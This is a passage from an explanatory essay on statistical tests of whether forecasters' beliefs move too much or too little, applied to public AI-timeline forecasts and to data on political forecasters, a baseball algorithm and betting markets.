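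3. Before the first update there has been no movement, so the sum starts at u. Dividing by u gives a ratio that starts at 1 and can never be negative.
4. The probability that such a ratio ever reaches a number c is at most 1/c. This is Ville's inequality.

The ratio also equals 1 + (excess movement)/u. For Greenblatt, it is 1 + 0.055/0.1875 = 1.29, so a rational forecaster could reach his level of excess movement up to 77% of the time (1/1.29 = 0.77). Rejecting rationality at the 5% level requires a ratio of at least 20.

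Ville's inequality can be explained with gambling. Someone who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets, never risking more than they have, can reach £20 at most one time in twenty. If they could reach it more often, they could stop each time they got there and come out ahead on average, which is impossible with fair bets. Vovk (2023), in *Logic of subjective probability*, uses this idea as a general test of forecasters. An imaginary Sceptic bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds, and the Sceptic's winnings measure how badly the forecasts have done. In the movement test, the Sceptic bets that beliefs will move back towards 50%.

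The bound still holds if an analyst recalculates the ratio after every new blog post and stops when it looks worst, because the fourth step covers the chance that the ratio ever reaches a given level. It also holds under selective publication, which can bias average excess movement, as long as the decision to publish depends only on what the forecaster knows at the time. The forecaster who went from 20% to 50% after a good test result, and published nothing after a bad one, would show a ratio of (0.09 + 0.25)/0.16 = 2.1. Her chance of showing a ratio that high was 32%, below the bound of 47%.

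The cutoffs for resolved sequences also apply to open questions, because total movement never decreases. If it is unlikely to exceed 2.07 by the end, it is at least as unlikely to have exceeded 2.07 by today. For a forecaster who started at 50%, the cutoff is a stricter test than a ratio of 20, which requires movement of about 4.75 if the present belief is near 50%. For someone who started at 10%, the ratio is slightly stricter.

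### Wavering and surprise

Suppose a forecaster gives 10%, 25%, 50%, 35%, 20% and then 40% to one event. Most people would call this wavering.

| Belief | Movement so far | Present uncertainty | Sum | Ratio to starting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.090 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.210 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.0850 | 0.2500 | 0.335 | 3.7 |
| 35% | 0.1075 | 0.2275 | 0.335 | 3.7 |
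| 20% | 0.1300 | 0.1600 | 0.290 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 0.1700 | 0.2400 | 0.410 | 4.6 |

The movement is 0.17, the ratio is 4.6 and the bound is 0.22, so the test does not reject the hypothesis that the forecaster is rational. Vovk suggests reading such ratios on the statistician Harold Jeffreys's scale, where a ratio between about 3.2 and 10 counts as "substantial" evidence against the forecaster. That label seems too strong here, because a rational forecaster might produce a ratio this high about one time in five.

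Most of the ratio comes from the climb to 50%, and the wavering afterwards adds less than 1. A single jump from 10% to 50% gives the same final ratio, because the movement of 0.16 and the uncertainty of 0.25 again add up to 0.41. A rational forecaster at 10% who expects news that will take her to either 50% or 0% makes that jump one time in five. The bound of 0.22 is therefore close to the best possible, and no other calculation using the same ratio could justify a rejection for this sequence.

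A forecaster who jumps once from 1% to 50% fails the test, even though she never wavered. The starting uncertainty is 0.0099, the movement is 0.2401 and the present uncertainty is 0.25, so the ratio is about 50 and the bound is 0.02. The test rejects because someone who gives an event 1% should have at most a 1 in 50 chance of ever giving it 50%. Perhaps she was unlucky, the 1% was too low to begin with, or she overreacted to the news. She may also have counted that news several times, but a rejection from one jump doesn't favor this explanation over the others.

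### Eli Lifland's forecast for 2036

Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, has changed his forecasts in both directions. In 2021, according to the project's history of its members' views, he gave "more than a 10% chance" of transformative AI by 2036. In July 2022 he gave about 20%, after AI did much better than he expected on two benchmarks. From 2024 on, the history lists only median dates for AGI, so the probabilities for 2036 have to be interpolated.

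One simple rule assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. The chance of arrival by a deadline is then 1 − 2^(−d/m), where d is the number of years to the deadline and m is the number of years to the median. In January 2024, for example, Lifland's median of 2038 was 14.5 years away and a mid-2036 deadline was 12.5 years away, which gives 45%. The table rounds to the nearest 5%.

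| Date | Published forecast | Chance by mid-2036 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | More than 10% by 2036 | 10% | 1.0 |
| July 2022 | About 20% by 2036 | 20% | 1.9 |
| January 2024 | Median 2038 | 45% (interpolated) | 3.6 |
| Mid-2024 | Median 2035 | 55% (interpolated) | 3.7 |
| December 2024 | Median 2032 | 65% (interpolated) | 3.6 |
| April 2025 | Median 2031 | 70% (interpolated) | 3.4 |
| July 2025 | Median 2033 | 60% (interpolated) | 3.8 |
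| November 2025 | Median 2035 | 55% (interpolated) | 3.9 |
| January 2026 | Median January 2035 | 55% (interpolated) | 3.9 |
| April 2026 | Median about mid-2033 | 60% (interpolated) | 3.9 |

The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported in April. Movement over the whole sequence is 0.11 and present uncertainty is 0.24, so the ratio is (0.11 + 0.24)/0.09 = 3.9 and the bound is about 0.26. A bound that high is no reason to reject rational updating.

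The interpolation rule is crude. Applied to Lifland's July 2022 median of 2050, it gives 29% by mid-2036, whereas he said about 20%. But subtracting ten points from every interpolated value only changes the bound to 0.28, because steps that start near 50% have little effect on it. The bound is more sensitive to the first entry, and rises to 0.37 if "more than 10%" meant 15%.

A bigger problem is that the event changes between the second and third rows, from transformative AI to AGI. A sequence should end whenever the event changes, so the record splits into two. The first sequence runs from 10% to 20% and has a ratio of 1.9. The second starts at 45% and includes all the back and forth of 2024 to 2026, but its ratio is only 1.1, with a bound of 0.89. The swings that make the record look unstable therefore add almost no evidence that Lifland's beliefs move too much.

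One of these updates may have counted the same evidence twice. Lifland doesn't remember exactly why his median fell from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Those people may have been reacting to evidence he had already taken into account. Even if they were, the step from 45% to 55% adds only 0.01 to his excess movement.

His later forecasts don't strengthen the case against him. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that their timelines had become slightly shorter. In November they gave a joint probability of 35–65% for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, which suggests that his own probability for 2036 is now well above 60%. Any rise from 60% lowers the ratio; at 90% it would be 3.2.

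### How many swings a rejection needs

A ten-point change adds 0.01 to movement and a twenty-point change adds 0.04. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, this is how many such changes it takes to reach each cutoff:

| Cutoff | Ten-point changes | Twenty-point changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 125 |
| 2.69 | 269 | 68 |
| 2.07 | 207 | 52 |
| 1.31 (not proved) | 131 | 33 |

A forecaster who published every quarter and moved by twenty points each time would need 13 years to reach the best proven cutoff. Lifland's sequence started at 10%, so he needs less movement. His sum of movement and uncertainty is 0.35 and would have to reach 1.8. If he alternated between 60% and 50%, he would need 145 more changes, or 36 years of quarterly updates. If he alternated between 60% and 40%, he would need 37 more changes, or a little over nine years, which is about the time left before 2036.

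We can also expect a rational forecaster to change their mind a lot. Thomas Kwa made this point about the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. A belief that moves one point at a time takes 2,500 steps, on average, to get from 50% to certainty. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that is four or five one-point changes a week. Kwa expected fewer in practice, because some news is much bigger than the rest and many people don't start at 50%. He still guessed that an ideal market price would move by a point in perhaps half of all weeks.

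A commenter named Lawrence replied that beliefs need not move in small steps. With ten-point steps, the expected number of steps falls from 2,500 to 25. He also described someone who sees a 50% chance of doom, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no warning. Each quiet week lowers this person's probability by about a tenth of a point, and it changes by more than one point only if doom arrives.

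Both forecasters have expected movement of 0.25. The first forecaster's is spread over thousands of small changes, while nearly all of the second's comes from one possible jump. Kwa and Lawrence later agreed that the mathematics permits either pattern, but that the no-warning model almost never fits a sufficiently smart agent. This seems right for AI, where new models and test results come out all the time. But it is a claim about the evidence, and the movement test is useful mainly because it works without such claims.

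Another reader of Kwa's post worried about updating too much, because their p(doom) often moved by five points within one to three weeks. They calculated that a belief starting at 50% should move that much about 100 times over ten years, or slightly less than once a month. At one change every two weeks, the reader would reach the expected movement of 0.25 in about four years, which does look like too much. But at that rate it would take more than 800 changes, or about 32 years, to pass the cutoff of 2.07. A single sequence can therefore move much more than expected from a rational forecaster and still be far below the cutoff for rejection.

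### Why one sequence can't show too little movement

There is no lower cutoff to match the upper ones. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and who has a 50% chance of avoiding one. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises a rational observer's belief that he will win. If he makes no gaffe in a 100-day campaign, the belief climbs from 50% to 100% in steps of less than one point, and the total movement is about 0.003. In a longer campaign the movement would be even smaller, so a critic who rejected every record with tiny movement would wrongly reject this observer half the time.

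The difficulty is even greater when the question is still open, because the informative news may not have arrived yet. A rational forecaster who learns nothing relevant for ten years doesn't change their forecast during that time.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has kept his forecast unusually steady. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported that he expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028. At the end of 2011, Legg wrote that he was again leaving his forecast unchanged, with an average arrival date of 2028 and 2025 as the most likely year. In 2023 he still gave even odds that it would arrive by 2028 (IBTimes UK, *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, 2023). He gave the same odds again in an interview with Hannah Fry (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*).

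If we treat these statements as one sequence, Legg stayed at about 50% for well over a decade, through the arrival of large language models. His movement over that time is zero, whereas a rational forecaster starting at 50% should expect movement of 0.25 by the time the answer is known. His uncertainty did not change either, so his excess movement is zero and his ratio is 1. A single large change in his forecast would also have left the ratio at 1, because a step that starts at 50% adds no excess movement.

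Legg may have stayed at 50% out of stubbornness. But staying there would also have been rational if he thought AI progress up to the mid-2020s would look much the same whether AGI arrived just before 2028 or some years after. We can't tell from his record which explanation is correct.

Legg's forecast also looks steady partly because the comparison uses his 50% date, which stayed at 2028. The range Al Fin reported had a 90% chance of containing the arrival date and ended in 2036, which suggests that Legg gave about 95% to arrival by then. He later told another interviewer that human-level AI had a 90% chance of arriving by 2050, so his probability for 2036 must have fallen. The event he was forecasting may also have changed. Legg first forecast "human level" AI, and The Decoder describes minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. If this is an easier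 target than the one he had in mind in 2011, keeping the same probability would hide a loss of confidence in the original forecast.

### Choosing whom to test

The bounds hold if the analyst chose the forecaster before looking at the record. But people usually notice a forecaster because their beliefs seemed to swing a lot, and the bounds don't apply as stated to a forecaster chosen for that reason.

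The forecaster who jumped from 1% to 50% had a ratio of about 50 and a bound of 0.02. If an analyst had followed ten such forecasters and picked her for having the most dramatic change, the relevant probability would be the chance that at least one of the ten would reach that ratio by luck. That chance can be as high as ten times 0.02, or 20%, so the test would no longer reject. In general, an analyst who picks the most extreme of k forecasters needs a ratio of 20k to reject at the 5% level. k should include everyone whose record would have attracted attention if it had looked odd. For public forecasts about AI, that could easily be fifty people, which would raise the required ratio to 1,000.

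The same correction applies to the choice of question, because a forecaster who publishes a full probability curve has a separate belief sequence for every deadline, and an analyst can search for the one that moved most. Ville's inequality lets the analyst stop at any time, but the sequence has to begin at the first available forecast or at a date chosen without looking at what followed. An analyst who started Lifland's record at its lowest point would make the ratio large by choosing a small starting uncertainty. Vovk also warns that such a test is valid only if the analyst records the observations in full, under rules set in advance.

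Selection of this kind makes rejection too easy, so it doesn't weaken a result like Lifland's, where even the uncorrected bound is 0.26. An analyst who already suspects a forecaster because of their past swings can avoid the problem by choosing the question now, starting the sequence at the forecaster's next published probability, and testing only the changes after it.

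## Pooling many questions answered by the same forecaster

Combining many questions answered by the same forecaster gives results much sooner than testing a single sequence. A rational forecaster's expected excess movement is zero at every step on every question, so chance deviations should roughly cancel over many steps. Augenblick and Rabin's main test checks whether the average excess is too far from zero for chance to explain.

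### The two numbers to report

The calculation treats each change in a belief as one observation. With n changes, let X be their average excess movement and s the standard deviation of the n excess movements. Then

Z = √n × X / s

If the forecaster is rational and n is large, Z is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. A large positive Z means too much movement, and a large negative Z means too little.

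The second number is normalized excess movement:

average movement / average uncertainty reduction

In this invented example, a forecaster answers three questions about AI in January, revises the answers in April, July and October, and learns the outcomes at the end of December.

| Question | January | April | July | October | Outcome | Movement | Starting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
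| Benchmark | 20% | 40% | 20% | 50% | 0 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Automation | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 1 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Accident | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Each of the twelve changes has an excess movement of (2p − 1)(p − p′):

| Question | April | July | October | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Automation | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Accident | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.12 | −0.08 |

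These add up to 0.58, so X is 0.58/12 = 0.048. Their standard deviation is 0.082, and Z is 3.46 × 0.048/0.082, which is 2.04 when calculated from the unrounded values. Total movement is 1.04 and total uncertainty reduction is 0.46, so normalized excess movement is 1.04/0.46 = 2.26. The forecaster moved more than twice as much as expected, and the test would narrowly reject rational updating at the 5% level.

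Augenblick and Rabin recommend reporting both Z and normalized excess movement because Z depends on both the size of the error and the amount of data, so even a tiny bias produces a large Z if the record is long enough. The average excess X is also hard to interpret alone. An average of 0.01 is 4% too much movement if uncertainty falls by 0.25 per step, but 100% too much if it falls by 0.01. Normalized excess movement shows the size of the error directly, but not whether luck could explain it.

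The pooled ratio should be the average movement divided by the average uncertainty reduction, not the average of the ratios of individual steps, because a single step's ratio can be meaningless. The benchmark forecast's rise from 20% to 40% has a movement of 0.04 and an uncertainty reduction of −0.08, which gives a ratio of −0.5. Whole records have the same problem when the questions are still open. Ryan Greenblatt's three forecasts have a normalized figure of −1.4. For open questions about AI, X and Z are often the only usable results.

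Pooling also makes it possible to detect too little movement, which is impossible with a single sequence. Augenblick and Rabin prove, without using the normal approximation, that the total movement of 200 independent resolved sequences starting at 50% averages 50 and has at least a 95% probability of falling between 14.6 and 85.4. With 20 sequences, the average is 5 and the upper limit is 16.2, but there is still no lower limit.

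### Why total movement should be at least 3

The normal approximation can fail badly even when n is large. One example is the politician with a 50% chance of getting through a 100-day campaign without a gaffe. If he succeeds, almost every step in a rational observer's belief has slightly negative excess movement, and Z is about −13. The test would therefore reject this observer half the time, based on almost no movement.

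Requiring a minimum number of observations doesn't solve this, because a longer campaign would only make Z more extreme. Augenblick and Rabin looked for a minimum amount of movement. They built more than 300,000 mixtures of the one-step excess movements that rational updating can produce. They drew 1,000 samples from each mixture, with enough observations in each sample to reach a given total movement, and counted how often a test at the 5% level rejected.

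| Minimum total movement | Mixtures with under 10% false rejections | Mixtures with under 7.5% false rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 61% |
| 1 | 90% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 82% |
| 2 | 96% | 90% |
| 2.5 | 97% | 93% |
| 3 | 97% | 93% |

They chose 3 because the improvement levels off there, and they describe the choice as arbitrary. A few extreme mixtures still produced many false rejections when total movement was above 5.

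For resolved sequences, they suggest an alternative rule that the starting uncertainties should add up to at least 3. An analyst can check this before the forecaster has revised anything, which helps with planning. The rule requires 12 questions that start at 50%, with an uncertainty of 0.25 each, or about 33 that start at 10%, with 0.09 each. For questions about unlikely catastrophes that start at 1%, it requires about 300.

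Existing AI forecasts have far too little total movement for this test. Eli Lifland's ten forecasts for 2036 have total movement of 0.11, and Greenblatt's three have 0.03. A record made up only of ten-point changes would need 300 of them to have enough. The invented record above has total movement of only 1.04, so its Z of 2.04 isn't trustworthy either.

Augenblick and Rabin mention a bound for small records that avoids the normal approximation. If T is the total excess movement of n independent steps, the probability of a total at least that far from zero is at most

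2 × exp(−2T² / sum of (2p − 1)²)

where the sum covers the starting belief p of every step. For the invented record, T is 0.58 and the sum is 2.28. The bound comes out at about 1.5, and since every probability is below that, it gives no grounds for rejection.

### How often the test catches a biased forecaster

To see how well the test works, Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who start at 50% and receive 100 signals per question, each correct 75% of the time. After a favourable signal, a rational forecaster multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 3. A forecaster who overweights each signal by 20% raises that ratio to the power 1.2, multiplying the odds by about 3.7. The table shows how often the test rejected rational updating for this forecaster and several others.

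| Simulated forecaster | 10 sequences | 30 sequences | 100 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreacts (exponent 1.2 on each signal) | 10% | 23% | 62% |
| Underreacts (exponent 0.85 on each signal) | 13% | 25% | 63% |
| Neglects earlier beliefs (exponent 0.95 on the old odds) | 9% | 25% | 70% |
| Overweights earlier beliefs (exponent 1.2 on the old odds) | 38% | 76% | 100% |
| Updates correctly but starts at 60% instead of 50% | 5% | 5% | 6% |

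With 30 sequences, the test misses the 20% overreaction more than three times out of four, so passing it is only weak evidence that a forecaster doesn't overreact. With 100 sequences, the test still misses it 38% of the time. The test is more sensitive to base-rate neglect, detecting a 5% underweighting of the old odds about as easily as a 20% overweighting of the news.

The same simulations measured how often the test rejects a rational forecaster, which should be 5% of the time.

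| Chance that each signal is correct | 10 sequences | 30 sequences | 100 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% or 65% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 75% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| 85% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| 95% | 35% | 15% | 5% |

The failures in the last row occur because reversals are rare but large. When signals are 95% correct, the first one moves a belief from 50% to, say, 95%, with no excess movement. The second signal agrees with the first 90.5% of the time and moves the belief to 99.7%, for an excess of −0.04. Otherwise the belief returns to 50%, for an excess of 0.405. In a sample of ten sequences, the chance that the second signal agrees with the first in all ten is 0.905¹⁰, or 37%. Nearly every excess movement is then negative, and the test result wrongly implies that beliefs move too little. This accounts for most of the false rejections with ten sequences. Strong signals in a short record therefore mainly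 make a negative Z less reliable.

Thirty sequences starting at 50% have expected movement of 7.5, well above the minimum of 3, but the false-rejection rate is still 15%. Unlikely events can also cause false rejections. Suppose a rational forecaster gives 10% to each of 34 independent events and never revises before the outcomes. The starting uncertainties add up to just over 3. The chance that exactly one event happens is 10%, and Z is then −2.4. The rule based on actual movement would stop the test because total movement would be only 1.14. Requiring a record to pass both versions of the rule is safer.

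### One model release can move every answer

The formula for Z treats all n changes as separate pieces of evidence, but changes on different AI questions rarely are. A surprisingly good model may lead a forecaster to raise the chances of a benchmark result this year, AGI before 2030 and an AI catastrophe, all on the same afternoon. If all three beliefs start below 50%, each step has positive excess movement. Rewording a question so that "yes" becomes "no" leaves its excess movement unchanged, so it doesn't solve the problem.

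Economists met the same problem with inflation forecasts. Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, studied the average forecasts of about 70 British fund managers for inflation in seven Decembers. The managers usually revised each forecast every month for two years. The paper explains that a fall in the exchange rate would lead a rational forecaster to raise the inflation forecasts for both of the next two years. Bakhshi and colleagues tested jointly whether revisions averaged zero and were unrelated to earlier revisions. When they treated all revisions as independent, the p-value rounded to 0.00. When they allowed revisions made at the same time to be correlated, it rose to 0.17, with the same data and estimated coefficients. The average revision, tested alone, still differed significantly from zero.

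*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) gives a formula for the effect of such correlation on variance. If M observations in a group all have correlation ρ with one another, the true variance of their average is 1 + (M − 1)ρ times the variance calculated by assuming independence. For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 10.5, so the 20 answers carry about as much information as two independent ones, or as much as one if the correlation is perfect.

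The remedy is to add up the excess movements of all questions for each date, and then treat the dates as the observations. If there are G dates, the formula becomes

Z = √G × (average of the date totals) / (standard deviation of the date totals)

In the invented record, the totals for the four dates are 0.36, −0.08, 0.38 and −0.08. Their mean is 0.145 and their standard deviation is 0.225, so Z is 2 × 0.145/0.225 = 1.29, and the test no longer rejects. The first calculation gave an apparent rejection at 2.04 because the forecaster's answers all rose in April and October, and it counted each rise three times.

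This method needs no further adjustment for changes on different dates. A rational forecaster's total for October has an expected value of zero whatever happened in April and July, so the date totals are uncorrelated even though they involve the same questions. This holds only if all the answers cover the same periods. If the forecaster updates one question from January to March and another from February to April, both changes include the news from February to March. An analyst should combine overlapping periods into one longer period.

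MacKinnon and colleagues describe two rules of thumb for when it is unclear how broadly to group, for example by week or by month. One is to use the broadest feasible groups, and the other is to use the grouping that gives the largest standard error. Groups that are too narrow cause false rejections, and collecting more data makes this worse if the number of groups stays the same. Groups that are too broad make real errors harder to detect and can also cause some false rejections when few groups remain.

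When there are few dates, a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom is a better reference for Z than the normal distribution. With four dates, this raises the 5% cutoff from 1.96 to 3.18. MacKinnon and colleagues also recommend recalculating the result with each group left out in turn, to see whether one of them dominates. Leaving out either April or October reduces the total excess in the invented record from 0.58 to about 0.2.

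A very large dataset can still contain few independent observations. When Akke and colleagues tested language models that choose scientific experiments, they extracted 673,702 beliefs, but these came from experiments on only seven datasets. To estimate the uncertainty of their results, they resampled whole datasets first, then the models, prompts and repeated runs within them. The minimum-movement rule needs similar care. The simulations behind it don't model questions that share news, so its assumptions don't hold for twelve questions that are all affected by the same three model releases.

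### Designing a record worth testing

An analyst who can ask the forecaster new questions has more options than one who must rely on old blog posts. The analyst can ask questions that resolve soon, request updates at regular intervals, or ask about several deadlines for the same event.

Short-dated questions add the most movement, because each new question brings new uncertainty to resolve. If evidence arrives evenly, twelve ten-year questions that start at 50% produce expected movement of 0.3 a year, so they take all ten years to reach 3. Twelve three-month questions that also start at 50% reach 3 in three months.

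Those questions can't show whether the forecaster's beliefs move too much unless the forecaster updates before the outcome. Twelve beliefs that stay at 50% until the outcome satisfy the minimum-movement rule but provide no evidence, because a step from 50% always has zero excess movement. A question that starts elsewhere and has no updates tests only the starting belief. Someone who gives 10% to many events, of which 20% happen, has an average excess of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 per question without having responded to any evidence.

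Regular elicitation shows how the forecaster got from the first belief to the outcome and increases the number of dates, though it doesn't raise a rational forecaster's expected movement on a resolved question. It also prevents the forecaster from choosing when to report. *Lumpy Forecasts* (Baley and Turén, 2024) finds that professional forecasters change their inflation forecasts infrequently and by large amounts, and reproduces this pattern in a model where each revision has a fixed cost. An analyst who waits for voluntary updates may therefore get few of them.

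Asking very often is also a problem, because careless reporting adds apparent movement each time. If reports have random errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points, weekly reports for a year add about 0.04 to measured movement, or 17% of the expected total for a question that starts at 50%. Monthly reports add about 4%. Asking monthly seems a reasonable compromise for AI, with all questions answered on the same day so that the periods match.

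Asking about extra deadlines for the same event usually adds little information. A forecaster's probabilities of AGI before 2029 and before 2030 respond to almost the same news, and their excess movements fall on the same dates. However, two deadlines are much more informative if the forecaster's probabilities for them are on opposite sides of 50%.

Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to AGI before 2029 and 80% to AGI before 2040. Good news should raise these beliefs to 30% and 90%, and bad news, which is equally likely, should lower them to 10% and 70%. After good news, a rational forecaster has an excess of 0.06 on the first question and −0.06 on the second. Bad news reverses the signs. The total is zero either way, so luck doesn't affect it.

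If the forecaster squares every likelihood ratio, good news takes the beliefs to 42% and 95%, and bad news takes them to 5% and 58%. The total excess is 0.042 in both cases, so the error shows up whichever way the news goes. Real news won't affect two deadlines this symmetrically, but even partial cancellation of the random excesses makes an error easier to see. Two deadlines at 20% and 25% would make it harder to see, because their random excesses would add up.

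If the forecaster gives probabilities for a full set of non-overlapping periods, such as before 2029, 2029 to 2034, and later or never, the test can use all of them. Augenblick and Rabin show that, on average, total movement across the periods must equal the total fall in uncertainty. This still gives only one observation per date.

A practical record might therefore contain ten open questions at any time, each lasting three months, with three or four ending each month. The deadlines are spread out because outcomes that all arrive on 31 December form a single date total. Starting beliefs of around 25% or 75% leave plenty of uncertainty and avoid the blind spot at 50%. After two and a half years, the forecaster would have completed about 100 questions, but on only 30 dates. The chance of catching a 20% overreaction would be lower than the 62% found for 100 independent sequences, because these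 questions share news and have fewer updates than the simulated ones.

The short questions should also be tested separately from the long ones. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If a forecaster gets mostly weak evidence about AGI in 2040 and strong evidence about next month's product releases, the two errors could cancel in a pooled average, leaving Z close to zero even though the forecaster updates badly on both.

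## What the test has found in people, markets and language models

Augenblick and Rabin tried their pooled test on three large datasets: volunteers' forecasts about world politics, an algorithm's forecasts of baseball games, and prices on the betting exchange Betfair. Their 2019 paper reports these results:

| | Political forecasters | Baseball algorithm | Betfair prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 291 | 11,753 | 286,257 |
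| Probabilities | 593,218 | about 930,000 | 7,422,530 |
| Total movement | 33,178 | 2,724 | 61,382 |
| Average excess per change | 0.0137 | −0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Z | about 4 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| Normalized excess movement | 1.20 | 0.93 | 1.05 |

All three datasets have far more total movement than the suggested minimum of 3, and the results are all unlikely to be due to chance. Betfair has the largest Z even though its deviation is only 5%, because its dataset is so big. The political forecasters have the smallest Z and the largest error.

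### Volunteers who forecast world politics

Researchers led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers recruited 3,408 forecasters through the email lists of professional societies, research centres and alumni associations. From 2011 to 2014 they gave probabilities for political events of their choice. The researchers encouraged them to update and paid them for taking part, but not for accuracy. On average their beliefs moved 20% too much, and 64% of the forecasters had positive excess movement. Positive excess movement would therefore be ordinary for someone who forecasts AI, such as Greenblatt.

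The Z of about 4 allows for correlation between one person's answers to different questions and between different people's answers to the same question. It doesn't allow for news that moves different people's answers to different questions, so it may be somewhat too high.

People who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. The correlation between the two scores was 0.23 across all forecasters, 0.55 when Augenblick and Rabin gave more weight to people with more assessments, and 0.71 among people with an above-average number of them. A score based on a handful of forecasts is mostly luck, which would explain why the first figure is so low. The two higher figures suggest that excess movement is a fairly stable individual trait, which is encouraging for testing a single person. But the correlation doesn't show whether that person habitually overreacts,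 counts evidence twice, or reports carelessly, since random reporting errors also raise the score.

Augenblick and Rabin doubt that careless reporting is the main cause of the excess movement. To explain all of it, reporting errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the true belief is 50%, which they consider implausibly large. Errors with a standard deviation of five points would still explain a little over a third of it.

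Some of the excess also comes from the final step to 0 or 1, when the outcome becomes known. Without those steps, average excess per change falls from 0.0137 to 0.0098, but the normalized figure rises from 1.20 to 1.32 because uncertainty falls much less before the outcome is known. The published totals imply that forecasters revised each answer only about once before it resolved, so the final steps make up nearly half of all changes. A rough calculation attributes about 60% of the total excess to those steps and 40% to the forecasters' own revisions. The excess in the final steps means that the last forecasts were too close to 0% or 100%. For AI questions that are still open, 1.32 is the better comparison.

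The earlier simulations showed that an error of about this size in an AI forecaster would be hard to detect even with 30 resolved questions.

### A baseball algorithm and a betting market

After every play, the baseball website Fangraphs estimates each team's chance of winning based on how often teams won from similar situations over roughly the previous ten years. In a May 2008 game, a game-tying home run in the eighth inning raised the San Diego Padres' chance from 26.8% to 59.6%. Over five seasons, these probabilities moved about 7% too little.

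Augenblick and Rabin suggest three ways an algorithm that averages real results could make such an error. Baseball may have changed, so that a lead that used to win 90% of games now wins more often. The categories may be so narrow that each contains few past games, which makes the estimates jumpy. Or they may be so broad that the algorithm uses a piece of information and later discards it. Suppose teams that lead 2–0 always win, but teams that lead 2–1 win 75% of the time. If the algorithm looks only at the current score, its estimate falls from 100% to 75% when a 2–0 lead becomes 2–1, even though the leading team is still certain to win. The second and third problems would cause too much movement, so only the first fits the result.

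The third problem also shows why a well-calibrated forecaster can still fail the test. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 75% chance happen 75% of the time, and the algorithm that discards information meets that standard. So does a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest piece of news and interprets that piece correctly. This forecaster's beliefs swing back and forth without becoming more certain, but calibration doesn't measure those swings because it compares each probability only with the outcome.

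Betfair matches people who want to take opposite sides of a bet, and the odds they agree on imply a probability. Augenblick and Rabin used bets placed during matches in five sports between 2006 and 2014, keeping only the first trade in each minute. Normalized excess movement was 1.05. It fell to 1.01 when they removed trades smaller than 1% of the average, apparently because these tiny trades had added noise to the prices. American football remained an exception at 1.16.

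Market prices came much closer to the rational standard than the individual volunteers did. Trading may cancel out some individual errors, but this comparison can't establish that, because the bettors were different people forecasting different events with their own money at stake.

### Weak and strong evidence

An average can be close to 1 because overreaction to weak evidence offsets underreaction to strong evidence. Augenblick and colleagues think both errors occur because people usually know which way a piece of news should move their beliefs, but not how far. Someone who knew only the direction would treat all news as moderately strong, and so would overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. Someone with a rough idea of the strength would still make both errors, but smaller ones.

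Their first experiment, in 2021, had 500 online participants. A computer chose one of two decks of cards with equal probability, then showed the participant one card from it. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds. The participant gave the probability that the card came from each deck and could win money for accuracy. Some pairs of decks were almost identical, so the card was very weak evidence. In other pairs, about 95% of one deck was a single suit.

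The average answers fit a simple formula. Let S be the strength of the evidence, defined as the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio (ignoring the sign). Participants updated as if the strength were

0.88 × S^0.76

Here is what the formula implies for someone who starts at 50%:

| Likelihood ratio | Correct belief | Belief implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 53.7% |
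| 1.8 | 64% | 64% |
| 4 | 80% | 76% |
| 10 | 91% | 84% |

Participants treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as it was. Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but they had rarely used evidence weak enough to show overreaction. When the two decks were identical and the card meant nothing, 96% of participants correctly stayed at 50%, so the overreaction was to evidence that had some value.

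A second experiment gave participants starting probabilities of 25%, 33% or 50% and found the same pattern. It also found slight base-rate neglect, but correcting for this hardly changed the results.

The third experiment used basketball instead of cards. Augenblick and colleagues described game situations to 500 American fans, told them a team's chance of winning, and asked for a new probability after each of the next four possessions. They compared the fans' answers with probabilities from an online calculator based on past games. A basket in the first quarter is weak evidence of who will win, and fans gave such events about 1.6 times the correct weight. In the fourth quarter, when a basket matters much more, fans gave it less than two-thirds of the correct weight. They switched from overreacting to underreacting around the third quarter.

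### Using time to resolution when strength is unknown

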